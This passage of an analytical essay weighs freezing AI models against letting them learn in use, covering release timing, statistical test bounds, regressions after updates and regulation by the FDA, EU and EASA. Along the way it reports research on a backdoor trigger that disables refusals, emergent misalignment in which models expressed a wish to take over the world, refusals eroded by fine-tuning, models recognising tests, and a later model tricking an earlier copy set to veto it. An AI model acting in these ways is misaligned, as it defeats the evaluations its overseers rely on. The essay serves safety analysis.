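| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | By May | |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Between early August and early October | More than 2 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | By early December | Less than 4 months |

Some of these dates are approximate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz places the publication of Opus 5.5's safety report about six weeks before 9 November. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* shows that OpenAI had not yet released Astra in early August. People outside the company were using it by 6 October. Fable and Opus are separate product lines, and a customer who used only Fable would have waited about five months for the next version. *Prosaic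 Continual Learning* assumes that a better model arrives every 50 days, which is therefore too optimistic for a single line but roughly right for a customer willing to switch between lines.

New models arrive faster inside the companies than they do in public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined several unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. So Anthropic had a new internal model every month or two, and the wait between public versions reflects decisions about testing, price and safety as well as training time.

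Developers can use what they learned from each version to build the next, such as which tasks users brought to it and where it failed. The developer and its series of models therefore learn continually in the broad sense, even though no single model does. AI systems increasingly help develop these new versions. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. If METR is right, frozen models are helping developers replace them sooner.

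Frequent releases don't keep a model's knowledge fully up to date, however. Let L be the time between a model's knowledge cutoff and its release, and I the time until the next version. Averaged over its period of use, the age of its knowledge is

L + I/2

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, L, the time between cutoff and release, was about eight months. With a new version every four months, the average age would be ten months. Doubling the number of releases would reduce it only to nine, while halving L would reduce it to six. A developer that wants its frozen models to know about recent events would gain more from releasing each one sooner after its cutoff than from releasing them more often, and web search would help more than either.

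Newer models aren't better for every user, either. Mowshowitz wrote in early December that GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest frontier model but had become less useful in several ways, and that he was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5. This is one person's experience, but he tries most new models, and he preferred one whose weights had not changed for two months. For him, the differences between the companies' models mattered more than Opus's lack of updates since its release.

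It is hard to tell from the commercial record whether competitive AI must keep learning after release. Frozen models have won the market for general assistants, but so far they have competed mostly with other frozen models. If freezing made all of them 20% less useful, their relative positions would not change and no customer could see the loss, so the record would look much the same as if freezing did no harm. The record does show that a company can currently lead the market with models it freezes at release, as long as it can also pay to train, test and release a new one every few months.

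Companies already show different versions of a system to different users to compare advertisements and code suggestions. A similar test of a general assistant, with one copy frozen and the other learning from use for several months, would show how much the assistant loses by being frozen.

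## What freezing makes testable

A developer who freezes a system gives up whatever it would have learned in use. In return, the developer knows that people are using the same weights that passed the tests. The value of knowing this depends on what a test can establish and how much of its result still holds after the weights change. In this section, an "update" means a change to the weights.

### What 3,000 clean trials establish

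Suppose CodeBot's developers give it 3,000 programming tasks, and none of its answers contains a dangerous mistake. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developers can reject, with 95% confidence, any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The borderline case is

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This is modest assurance for a widely used product, because at that rate a million daily requests would produce 1,000 dangerous mistakes. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take 3 million clean trials.

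The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the graders notice every failure. Thirty tasks reworded 100 times each provide much less evidence than 3,000 different tasks. If the graders miss half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

The result also applies only to a similar mix of inputs. If 30 of the 3,000 tasks involved passwords, the test shows only that CodeBot fails on fewer than about 10% of password tasks (3/30). If half of its users were building login systems, it could fail on about 5% of all requests without contradicting the test.

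A test can also miss a fault that only very unusual inputs trigger. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with three made-up words. On an ordinary safety test, 4.2% of its answers received the worst grade, compared with 63.3% when the three words were added. Freezing that model would have preserved the fault.

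Finally, the result applies only to the weights that the developers tested. If an updated version behaves differently on a share d of requests, all that follows from the old test is

new failure rate < 3/n + d

An update that changes 2% of answers therefore raises the bound from 0.1% to 2.1% until the developers test again.

### Better on average, worse on some tasks

An update can invalidate the inference even when it improves the model. Suppose CodeBot solves 90% of its test tasks in January and 92% after an update. The 2-point gain is the share of tasks that the update fixed minus the share that it broke, so it could come from fixing 6% and breaking 4%. Out of 1,000 tasks, CodeBot would then fail 40 that it used to solve, and the average score would not show this.

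Researchers first studied these broken answers, or negative flips, in image recognition. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two copies of a network that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images, so replacing one with the other would break about 5% of answers without improving accuracy. When Yan and colleagues trained a new network to stay close to the old one's outputs, especially on images the old one got right, negative flips fell from 6.44% to 2.35% with almost no loss of accuracy.

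Language models have the same problem. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of several models grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, using the same instructions each time. They counted the grades that matched a human's before an update but not after.

| Update | Change in accuracy, 2019 test set (points) | Change in accuracy, 2020 test set (points) | Correct grades lost, as a share of all grades |
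|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3.7 to 3.8 | +1.6 | −0.4 | 2.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite 3.1 to 3.5 | +7.3 | +3.1 | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | +13.0 | +16.9 | 6.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | −15.4 | −10.7 | 22.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | −20.2 | −21.6 | 28.0% |

Yu and colleagues describe the last column as shares of the older model's correct grades, but the figures fit the changes in accuracy only as shares of all grades. On that reading, GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of the grades its predecessor got right. With more structured instructions, the same update lost only 11.5% of grades, so part of the problem was that the original instructions suited the older model better. The larger loss therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 Mini was a worse model in general. A customer might have recovered much of the loss by rewriting the instructions, but would first have had to notice it.

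A model can answer the same question differently on different tries, so some broken answers are due to chance. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) accounted for this by asking each model 2,000 exam questions ten times. Qwen 3 was 2.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. It did reliably better on 15.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 12.7%. Randomly swapping the two versions' results could produce that many declines, so the count alone is not evidence of a general decline. But on the questions that changed, the typical shift was nine answers out of ten, which is far too large to be chance. Qwen 3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law, so a law firm that upgraded because of the higher average could have ended up with a worse assistant.

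These were small models with about 8 billion weights, and larger ones may be steadier. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips where the overall improvement was smaller, so systems that learn through frequent small updates may be especially prone to them. It also describes an adapter that reduced negative flips by about 40% in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

### Training on one subject can change behaviour on another

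Developers who update a model for legal work will probably test it on legal work, but they may not think to test whether it still refuses to help with fraud.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and helpful answers, then tested them on 330 requests that the makers' policies forbid. The share of answers with the worst harmfulness grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a small Llama 2 model. Mixing 500 safety examples into the training data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%, and 1,000 examples did no better.

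This is probably ordinary forgetting, since nothing in Alpaca rewards refusing. Later work on newer models is consistent with this. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training an adapter on school mathematics problems weakened refusals substantially, though less than training on harmful material did. It also describes a method that preserves refusals much better. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) notes that in some earlier experiments, about 100 harmless examples were enough to cause the full damage.

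In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a stranger effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws. The model then sometimes recommended violence or expressed a wish to take over the world when asked about subjects unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, did not have this effect. So training on code alone did not cause it, and the context of the flawed code seems to have mattered.

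It is less clear how often this happens. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original rate of 20% came from eight questions selected because their answers were interesting, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with the same model trained on secure code. Only two, each with more than 200 billion weights, showed the effect in both training runs.

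The effect also appeared late in training. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the task by the last saved copy that showed no significant sign of misalignment, so stopping earlier would usually have avoided the problem with little loss in task performance. But developers would have needed to know which behaviour to watch for, and a difference too small to be significant may still be real.

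Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested for a wider range of changes. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. If a model showed a behaviour at rate r before training and r′ after it, they scored the change as

(r′ − r) ÷ (1 − r)

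A rise from 20% to 60% would therefore score 0.5, because it is half of the largest possible rise. The eight models' average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. The two newest models had the lowest scores, which is encouraging, though Qwen3.8-27B may have scored lowest because the adapter could change only some of the parts that pass information between tokens. The model with the highest score also lost almost 7 points on tests of ability, so part of its apparent misalignment may have been ordinary mistakes.

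The most useful finding for anyone who has to test updates is that the short test with Betley's eight questions missed changes that the broader test detected. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a score of zero on the short test but a rise of 0.18 in discrimination on the broader one. Training on a dataset of wrong mathematics also produced a zero on the short test, but deception rose by 0.31 on the broader one.

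Most of these datasets were deliberately bad, and a careful company would try not to train on such material. But data from use can be faulty in ways nobody intended, as when Cursor's model learned to make broken tool calls because they avoided a penalty. The experiments show that the subject of the training data is a poor guide to which behaviours need testing, but they don't show how often an ordinary update causes this kind of harm.

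### What can change while the weights stay fixed

An agent with frozen weights can still change through its notes, and several studies from 2026 found that agents got worse as their notes accumulated.

*Hippo* (2026) studied agents built on a fixed model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers periodically tested each agent on the first 50 tasks it had seen and on 50 it never practised, without letting the tests change its notes. Agents using two existing note-keeping methods at first did better than an agent with no memory. Later they did worse, on both old and new tasks, although their notes were still growing. The paper suggests that new notes crowded out useful old ones, and that agents overrated their own flawed attempts and turned them into rules. The researchers' own method kept its advantage throughout, so the decline is not inevitable. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) also found that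 careless additions to memory made a fixed model worse at earlier tasks.

Notes can also affect safety. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reused its own experience over more than 800 steps of harmless web tasks. Its rate of unsafe behaviour on a separate test rose from about 52% to over 55% and never returned to its starting level. The rise is small relative to the starting rate and comes from one long experiment, but a filter for harmful notes would not have prevented it, because nothing in the agent's experience was harmful.

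Developers can deal with this by testing the weights and the notes together. If they save a copy of the notes, the 3/n bound applies to that combination until the notes change. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends running the same agent with its memory and with the memory reset, to see whether the notes caused a change in behavior.

New tools can turn a harmless output into a harmful one. If CodeBot suggests deleting the wrong folder, a programmer can ignore the suggestion. Once CodeBot has permission to run commands, the same output deletes the folder. The earlier test counted such suggestions as minor errors, so it now understates the harm even though the model has not changed.

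Parts that passed their own tests can also fail in combination. Suppose CodeBot writes a security flaw in 2% of its programs, and a separate frozen model checks the code before anyone uses it. In its own test, the checker missed 5% of flaws. If CodeBot's flaws are like those in the checker's test, the share of programs that reach users with a flaw is

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1%

But suppose that both models come from the same backbone, and half of CodeBot's flaws come from outdated information that they share. The checker misses all of these and 5% of the others, so the share is

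0.02 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 1.05%

That is about ten times as many, although both test results were correct. The checker's test used flaws from many sources, but in the combined system it checks only CodeBot's flaws. Developers can discover this only by testing the two parts together.

### Four partial remedies

A developer who wants a system to keep learning can still preserve some of the assurance that freezing gives.

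Developers can freeze the backbone and put everything new in an adapter. The whole model still needs testing, because even a tiny adapter can change its overall behaviour. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) caused emergent misalignment in a frozen model with 14 billion weights by training a single adapter with an inner dimension of 1 on bad financial advice.

Rao and colleagues also found that a test of such an adapter can give a developer too much confidence in it. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to cure the model's misalignment, and further bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the answers were of similar length, training on bad advice could misalign the model again.

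Freezing the backbone makes it possible to limit where the new tests apply. If a law firm's adapter is used only for that firm's requests, the old results remain valid for everyone else, and detaching the adapter restores exactly the model that passed the earlier tests.

Developers can also keep the previous version and return to its tested weights when something goes wrong, but somebody has to notice the problem first. If a new version makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 requests and users report one mistake in 100, it will handle about 100,000 requests before the first report arrives. If the new version has been writing notes, the developers have to restore the old notes as well.

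Rolling back an update can also break more than the update did. In Yu and colleagues' tests, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 changed 6.7% of grades from right to wrong, but moving back changed 21.8%, because the newer model was right much more often. Rollback is most useful soon after an update, before people rely on what the new version does better.

A regression suite, a fixed set of tests that developers rerun on every update, can catch a problem before release. Developers should compare answers one by one, because an average hides the ones that got worse, and should run each question several times. Cacioli estimates that three answers per question are enough for a fairly reliable comparison. The suite also has to cover subjects far from the update. A suite with only Betley's eight questions would miss the changes in deception and discrimination that Domingues and colleagues measured.

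Reusing a test suite gradually weakens it. If developers adjust a model until it passes the same 3,000 tasks, those tasks are no longer a random sample of what users ask, and the 3/n bound no longer applies. Even with fresh tasks, a version that fails 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000. A team that submitted 20 such versions would expect one to pass.

The remaining option is Byrnes's suggestion that an early copy of an AI could veto some of the later version's decisions. His worry that the copy would also hold back improvements is serious. Suppose an update fixes 60 of 1,000 tasks and breaks 40, and a copy from before the update vetoes every answer that contradicts its own. It blocks the 40 new mistakes but also the 60 improvements. It would probably also reject correct code for a library released after its training.

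Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested a more selective arrangement. They used warning signs, such as low confidence, to predict when a new version would get something wrong that the old one got right, and sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This produced a clear net gain in only one of three cases, by 1.8 percentage points, or about three of 164 programming problems. In the other two, using the old version for those requests lost about as many correct answers as it gained, or more. No single warning sign worked best for every task and update.

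Byrnes also worried that the later version might trick the copy, a risk that is harder to measure. An early copy passed its tests on requests from people, but as a judge it would read arguments from a more capable system, which those tests do not cover. A veto makes most sense for rare actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a customer's database, because an unnecessary delay does little harm and the copy can judge the action itself instead of the argument for it.

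### Whether learning in use makes evaluations expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that learning during use invalidates current safety evaluations. When a government institute tests a model and writes a report, the report applies to the model people use only because the model doesn't change after testing. If CodeBot's weights changed with every interaction, the report would gradually stop applying, even if nobody attacked the system or wanted it to change.

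The Initiative gives three examples of how this could happen. CodeBot could learn how to exploit software flaws from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. If it learns from user satisfaction, it could also start refusing less often, because most people who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose and are satisfied when it gives in. Or it could learn to recognise tests and be more careful during them.

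The argument is correct for a system whose weights change after every interaction. It is much weaker for one that learns in batches, like Cursor's, because although the evaluations go out of date every few hours, new ones replace them. Whether this is good enough depends on how thoroughly developers can test the system in a few hours, and on what the law requires them to repeat.

A model can gradually lose refusals even if developers test every version. Suppose CodeBot refuses 98% of the harmful requests in a suite of 500, and each update lowers this rate by half a percentage point. That is a change of two or three answers, which could be chance, so each update passes when compared with the version before it. After 20 updates, the rate is 88%. The developers would catch this if they also compared each version with the original, because the difference would grow to about 50 answers.

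Freezing a model doesn't stop it from recognising tests, though learning in use could make the problem worse. Qi and colleagues' model with the hidden trigger behaved well on ordinary test questions without any such learning.

The Initiative also distinguishes weights from notes more sharply than the evidence supports. It treats memory differently because a harmful note is easier to remove than a harmful pattern in the weights, which is a good reason to prefer notes. But agents with fixed weights also got worse as they accumulated notes, so an evaluation of the model alone can become outdated even if its weights don't change.

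One remedy the Initiative proposes is to require a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of the version that passed the tests. If that distance is the share of requests on which the two versions behave differently, then under the formula for an updated model, the bound on failures stays near 0.1% only if the model changes hardly any of its answers. That would leave it little room to learn. Limiting only changes to refusals and other safety-related behaviour would leave more room, because CodeBot could learn a new library without changing how it responds to a request for malware.

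Another proposal is to separate stable components, which hold the safety behaviour, from components that learn. This is difficult in present models because, as the Initiative itself points out, the same weights hold both the safety behaviour and what the model learns. A frozen safety filter outside the model is more practical, but as with CodeBot's checker, its test results remain valid only while the learning part produces the kind of output the filter was tested on.

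The Initiative also hopes that researchers will learn to identify the internal features that make a model refuse, then check after every update that those features are still there. Checking 50 known features would be far quicker than testing the model on thousands of requests. But current methods describe a model at one moment, and the Initiative acknowledges that nobody has mature tools for tracking these features through training.

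None of these remedies works well when every user has a separate set of weights that keeps learning. With 100,000 copies, nobody could run 3,000 trials on each. The developers could instead draw a random copy and a random task for each trial. If 3,000 such trials produced no failures, they could say that the average failure rate across all copies was below about 0.1% that week. But one copy in every 1,000 could still be failing at almost everything, and the people using those copies could not learn this from the test.

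## The cost of testing each new version

Developers rarely freeze an AI system for good, since they soon replace each fixed version with another. The cost of this depends on how quickly a version goes out of date, how long the tests take and how often a new version comes out. As before, "update" means a change to the weights.

### How often to release

Suppose CodeBot's developers lose r dollars a day for each day that has passed since its training data ended. If r is $100 and the training data ended 30 days ago, they lose $3,000 a day because customers leave or need help with outdated code. Testing a new version costs k dollars and delays its release by L days, and the developers release a new version every T days.

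As before, the average age of a version's knowledge while it is in use is L + T/2. The developers also pay for one round of tests every T days. Their average cost is therefore

daily cost = k/T + r(L + T/2)

Releasing more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

−k/T² + r/2 = 0, which gives T = √(2k/r)

If r is $100, testing costs $20,000 and the delay is 10 days, the best interval is √400, or 20 days. The developers then pay $1,000 a day for tests and lose $1,000 a day to the delay and another $1,000 a day as each version ages in use, for a total of $3,000 a day.

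| Days between releases | Tests, per day | Staleness, per day | Total, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $4,000 | $1,250 | $5,250 |
| 10 | $2,000 | $1,500 | $3,500 |
| 20 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| 40 | $500 | $3,000 | $3,500 |
| 90 | $222 | $5,500 | $5,722 |
| 365 | $55 | $19,250 | $19,305 |

A system that stays frozen for a year does far worse. When its knowledge is 365 days old, it loses $36,500 a day.

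All these figures are invented, and a real developer would struggle to estimate r. But a rough estimate is often good enough, because releasing twice or half as often as the formula recommends adds only 17% to the cost.

The delay L does not affect the best interval, but each extra day of delay adds $100 to the daily cost. In this example, finishing the tests in 5 days instead of 10 would save $500 a day, and halving their price would save about $590 a day.

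For a subject that hardly changes, with r at only 10 cents, the formula gives a best interval of 632 days. Cursor, by contrast, has released versions of its coding model as little as five hours apart. With tests at $20,000 a release, a five-hour interval would be best only if each day of staleness added about $920,000 to the daily cost. That figure falls to about $920 if automatic tests cost $20 a release. Cursor may have other reasons for its schedule, such as wanting data from users of the latest version.

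The formula assumes that losses grow steadily with age, but some of the prediction models that Vela and colleagues tested stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly. The developer of such a system would do better to monitor its errors and update it when they rise than to follow a fixed schedule.

### What a bad update costs

The formula treats testing purely as an expense because it leaves out the expected harm of a bad update, which is the reason for testing. Let q be the chance that a new version has a serious fault the tests miss, and H the harm it would do. Each release then costs k + qH instead of k, and the best interval becomes

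T = √(2(k + qH)/r)

If q is 1% and H is $5 million, the expected harm is $50,000 per release. The best interval between releases rises from 20 days to 37, and the daily cost rises from $3,000 to about $4,700. A developer who faces serious harm from a bad update should therefore release less often, unless smaller updates are much less likely to go wrong.

The same reasoning can help decide how long to test. An extra day of testing adds $100 in staleness costs to each of the 37 days a version is in use, or $3,700 in total. Leaving aside the cost of running the tests, the extra day is worth it if it lowers the chance of a serious fault from 1% to about 0.93%. But if the worst fault would cost only $50,000, removing the risk entirely would save just $500 a release, which is less than the extra day costs.

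Much of the harm from a bad update may fall on people other than the developer. If CodeBot writes a security flaw into a hospital's software, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. A developer that counts only its own losses will set H too low and test too little, which is one reason for regulators to get involved.

### Falling behind rivals

In a competitive market, r also depends on what rivals release in the meantime. METR's estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, or about every 110 days, allows a rough calculation. If every developer improves at that rate and one of them releases each model d days later than it could have, it falls behind by a factor of

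2^(d/110)

With a 30-day delay, rivals' models would have a time horizon about 1.2 times as long as the delayed developer's, and with a 90-day delay, about 1.8 times as long. If rivals' models had a time horizon of 27 hours, the delayed developer's would have one of about 22 hours with the 30-day delay and 15 hours with the 90-day delay.

A developer that falls behind by a factor of 1.8 does not lose revenue or customers in the same proportion, because most people don't give their assistant 27-hour tasks. On the illustrative success curve used earlier for METR's method, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds on 94% of one-hour tasks, and one with a 15-hour horizon on 91%. On 27-hour tasks, the rates are 50% and 38%. The delay would therefore matter most to customers with the longest and hardest work, and least to those who choose by price or have already built a product around one company's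 model.

How far the developer falls behind also depends on which stage the tests delay. If they delay only the release while work on the next model continues, the developer stays 30 days behind. If work on the next model has to wait as well, the delays add up, and after four versions the developer is 120 days behind, a factor of about 2.1.

A mandatory delay hurts each developer less if it applies to all rivals, because customers can't switch to a fresher model. Users still get every improvement later, and CodeBot still has no information about the March library. Developers outside the rule gain the full factor of 1.2 or 1.8, so how much the rule hurts the companies it binds depends on how many serious rivals it covers.

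### A wait before a model helps build the next

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would slow every leading developer at once. It would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, and speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. His plan includes both safety talks with China and continued limits on chip exports.

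Amodei's proposed speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period and may lengthen it.

This wait is different from a delay for testing before release. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Anthropic's version, which covers only "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". On that wording, the company could sell the new model on the first day or use it for safety research, and it could continue its capabilities research with the previous model.

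That last exception makes the wait easy for a developer to bear but limits its effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the proposal into the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate. In that simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays were this short because researchers kept working with an AI that was only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might give an extra year or two. The results depend on the assumptions of one forecasting model, but the explanation for the short delays is convincing.

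Häggström, who wants development to stop, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Even if each wait delayed progress by its full length, six waits would add only 84 days.

The waiting period also depends on developers releasing fixed versions. Anthropic's waiting period begins when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier. A model that updates its weights every few hours never finishes training, and no single update may be large enough to count as an advance. A rule for such a model would have to limit how much it could improve in a given time, which is much harder to check than a date.

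Anthropic has also delayed one model for longer, moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks, to improve security. Amodei said this freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. If the whole delay carries through to release while rivals continue at METR's rate, Anthropic will fall behind by a factor of about 1.3. It is hard to judge whether the delay was worthwhile, because the number of issues is little guide to how serious they were or how many the staff would have found anyway.

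### Medical devices and changes agreed in advance

When a regulator must approve every new version, each release costs more and takes longer. Medical devices in the United States have long been regulated this way. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. If the manufacturer needs to change it later, the FDA generally requires another submission.

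Suppose a medical program has the same costs as CodeBot, except that each update also needs a new submission, which adds 30 days and $100,000. The best interval between its releases rises from 20 days to 49, and its daily cost rises from $3,000 to about $8,900. These numbers are also invented, but they show why a manufacturer might leave an outdated model in use even when a better one is ready.

In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies for authorisation, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The current rules are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts:

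- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another marketing submission. But *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not general permission for a device to learn by itself, take on new uses or replace its model without restriction. The plan mainly makes it cheaper to move from one tested version to the next.

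*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The manufacturer retrained the model under a plan the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The manufacturer also had to check that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

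These requirements guard against declines that an average would hide and small losses that add up over many updates. The method suits Fibresolve because its job is narrow and doctors can determine whether a patient has the disease. CodeBot does too many things for its developers to describe with two numbers.

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Records for 72% of the plans included all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way to notify users.

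Dabek and colleagues call the low use of these plans a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers are still unknown. Timing may partly explain it, since the FDA authorised the first plan in the third quarter of 2023 and did not issue final guidance until December 2024. Some manufacturers may also not intend to update their devices often enough to justify writing a plan.

The study did not measure whether devices with plans received updates sooner, and there seems to be no published estimate of the time saved. Such an estimate would be one of the few direct measurements of the disadvantage of freezing under regulation. Researchers could compare the time from finished retraining to release for similar devices with and without plans. They would have to account for the possibility that manufacturers who already intend to update often are more likely to write plans.

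### European rules on systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act explicitly allows high-risk systems to keep learning after release. Under Article 43(4), a provider must repeat the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the law, after any substantial modification. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes are exempt if the provider defined them during the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

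This resembles the American approach, but its limits are less clear because the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define the changes. Saying that the system will learn from its users would hardly be enough, but a provider could not list every permitted change to the weights. A useful definition would probably set limits on the system's behaviour, such as a minimum accuracy for each group of users, and describe the tests that come before each change.

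Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that learn in use to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. Suppose a recruitment system favours applicants from a few universities, and the employer hires mostly the people it recommends. If the system then learns from those hires, its original preference will look increasingly sound. Freezing the weights stops them from absorbing this bias between versions, but the bias will return if the provider trains the next version on those hiring records.

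There are no results to show how well the exception works, because the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU postponed them when it amended the Act in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes this as the Act's first substantive amendment. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment and education, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk systems built into products that already fall under EU safety law moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates.

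Aviation is stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its March 2024 guidance to models that are "frozen" at the time of approval and excluded learning in operation. Even for frozen models, the agency said it would initially accept no components built with supervised learning (training on labelled examples) at the two highest assurance levels for aircraft, which broadly cover parts whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It explained that experience was limited and that methods for meeting some of the hardest requirements did not yet exist.

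In June 2026 the agency released a third version of the guidance for comment, adding reinforcement learning and systems that can operate with no person present (EASA, 2026). Reinforcement learning doesn't require learning in flight, since developers can train a model in a simulator and freeze it before approval. The announcement does not mention learning in operation. In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) recommended asking how an applicant will detect drift and declining performance after deployment. Even a frozen system on an aircraft needs this monitoring.

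The strict approach is probably less of a drawback in aviation than it would be for a coding assistant. An aircraft stays in service for decades, and runways change much more slowly than software libraries. A bad update could also kill hundreds of people. In the formula, r is small and H is enormous, so long intervals between versions make sense.

### Regulating a model that changes with each user

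Rules for approving changes in advance presuppose that somebody controls the changes. In the Lawfare article *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) considers what would happen if users changed a model's weights simply by using it.

He first argues that regulation often treats a model as a finished product. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply some rules only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, a rough measure of ability. That measure becomes less reliable if a model keeps gaining abilities in use. A test before release could show that the model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, but a copy then used for a year in a pharmaceutical company's laboratory might learn how. Eventually, at least as many different models as users could exist.

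Wilf-Townsend's second argument concerns responsibility. Suppose a developer trains a model not to discriminate by race, and another company adapts it for insurance. An insurance agent then uses it for months and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent may not have known how to detect or prevent the change, and the developer, which had the expertise, no longer controlled the model. At present AI companies have both the expertise and the control, which makes them the obvious target for regulation. He thinks learning in use would also weaken rules on the companies' general safety practices, because important changes would happen after the companies had finished their work.

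The best available reply comes from the medical and European rules, which he does not discuss. They show that a regulator can approve a process for changing a system, rather than only one version of it. *From Bench to Bedside* describes how the FDA oversees devices from design through use in practice. The insurance company could have a plan that lets its software learn new document formats but requires it to pass a discrimination test before any change takes effect. The company would be responsible for skipping the test, and the agent for deliberately disabling it.

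This answer works well for developers that update in batches, but less well for a general assistant whose weights change separately for each user. Nobody can list in advance everything such an assistant might usefully learn, and automatic tests might miss a dangerous ability that nobody expected a user to teach it.

One of Wilf-Townsend's own suggestions is to regulate how developers let their models change, which is close to this reply. He also considers continuous monitoring of individual copies but warns that it could threaten users' privacy. When users share a frozen model, an evaluator can learn a great deal from the developer's copy. If one person's conversations have changed the weights, the evaluator has to examine a model that may contain what that person told it.
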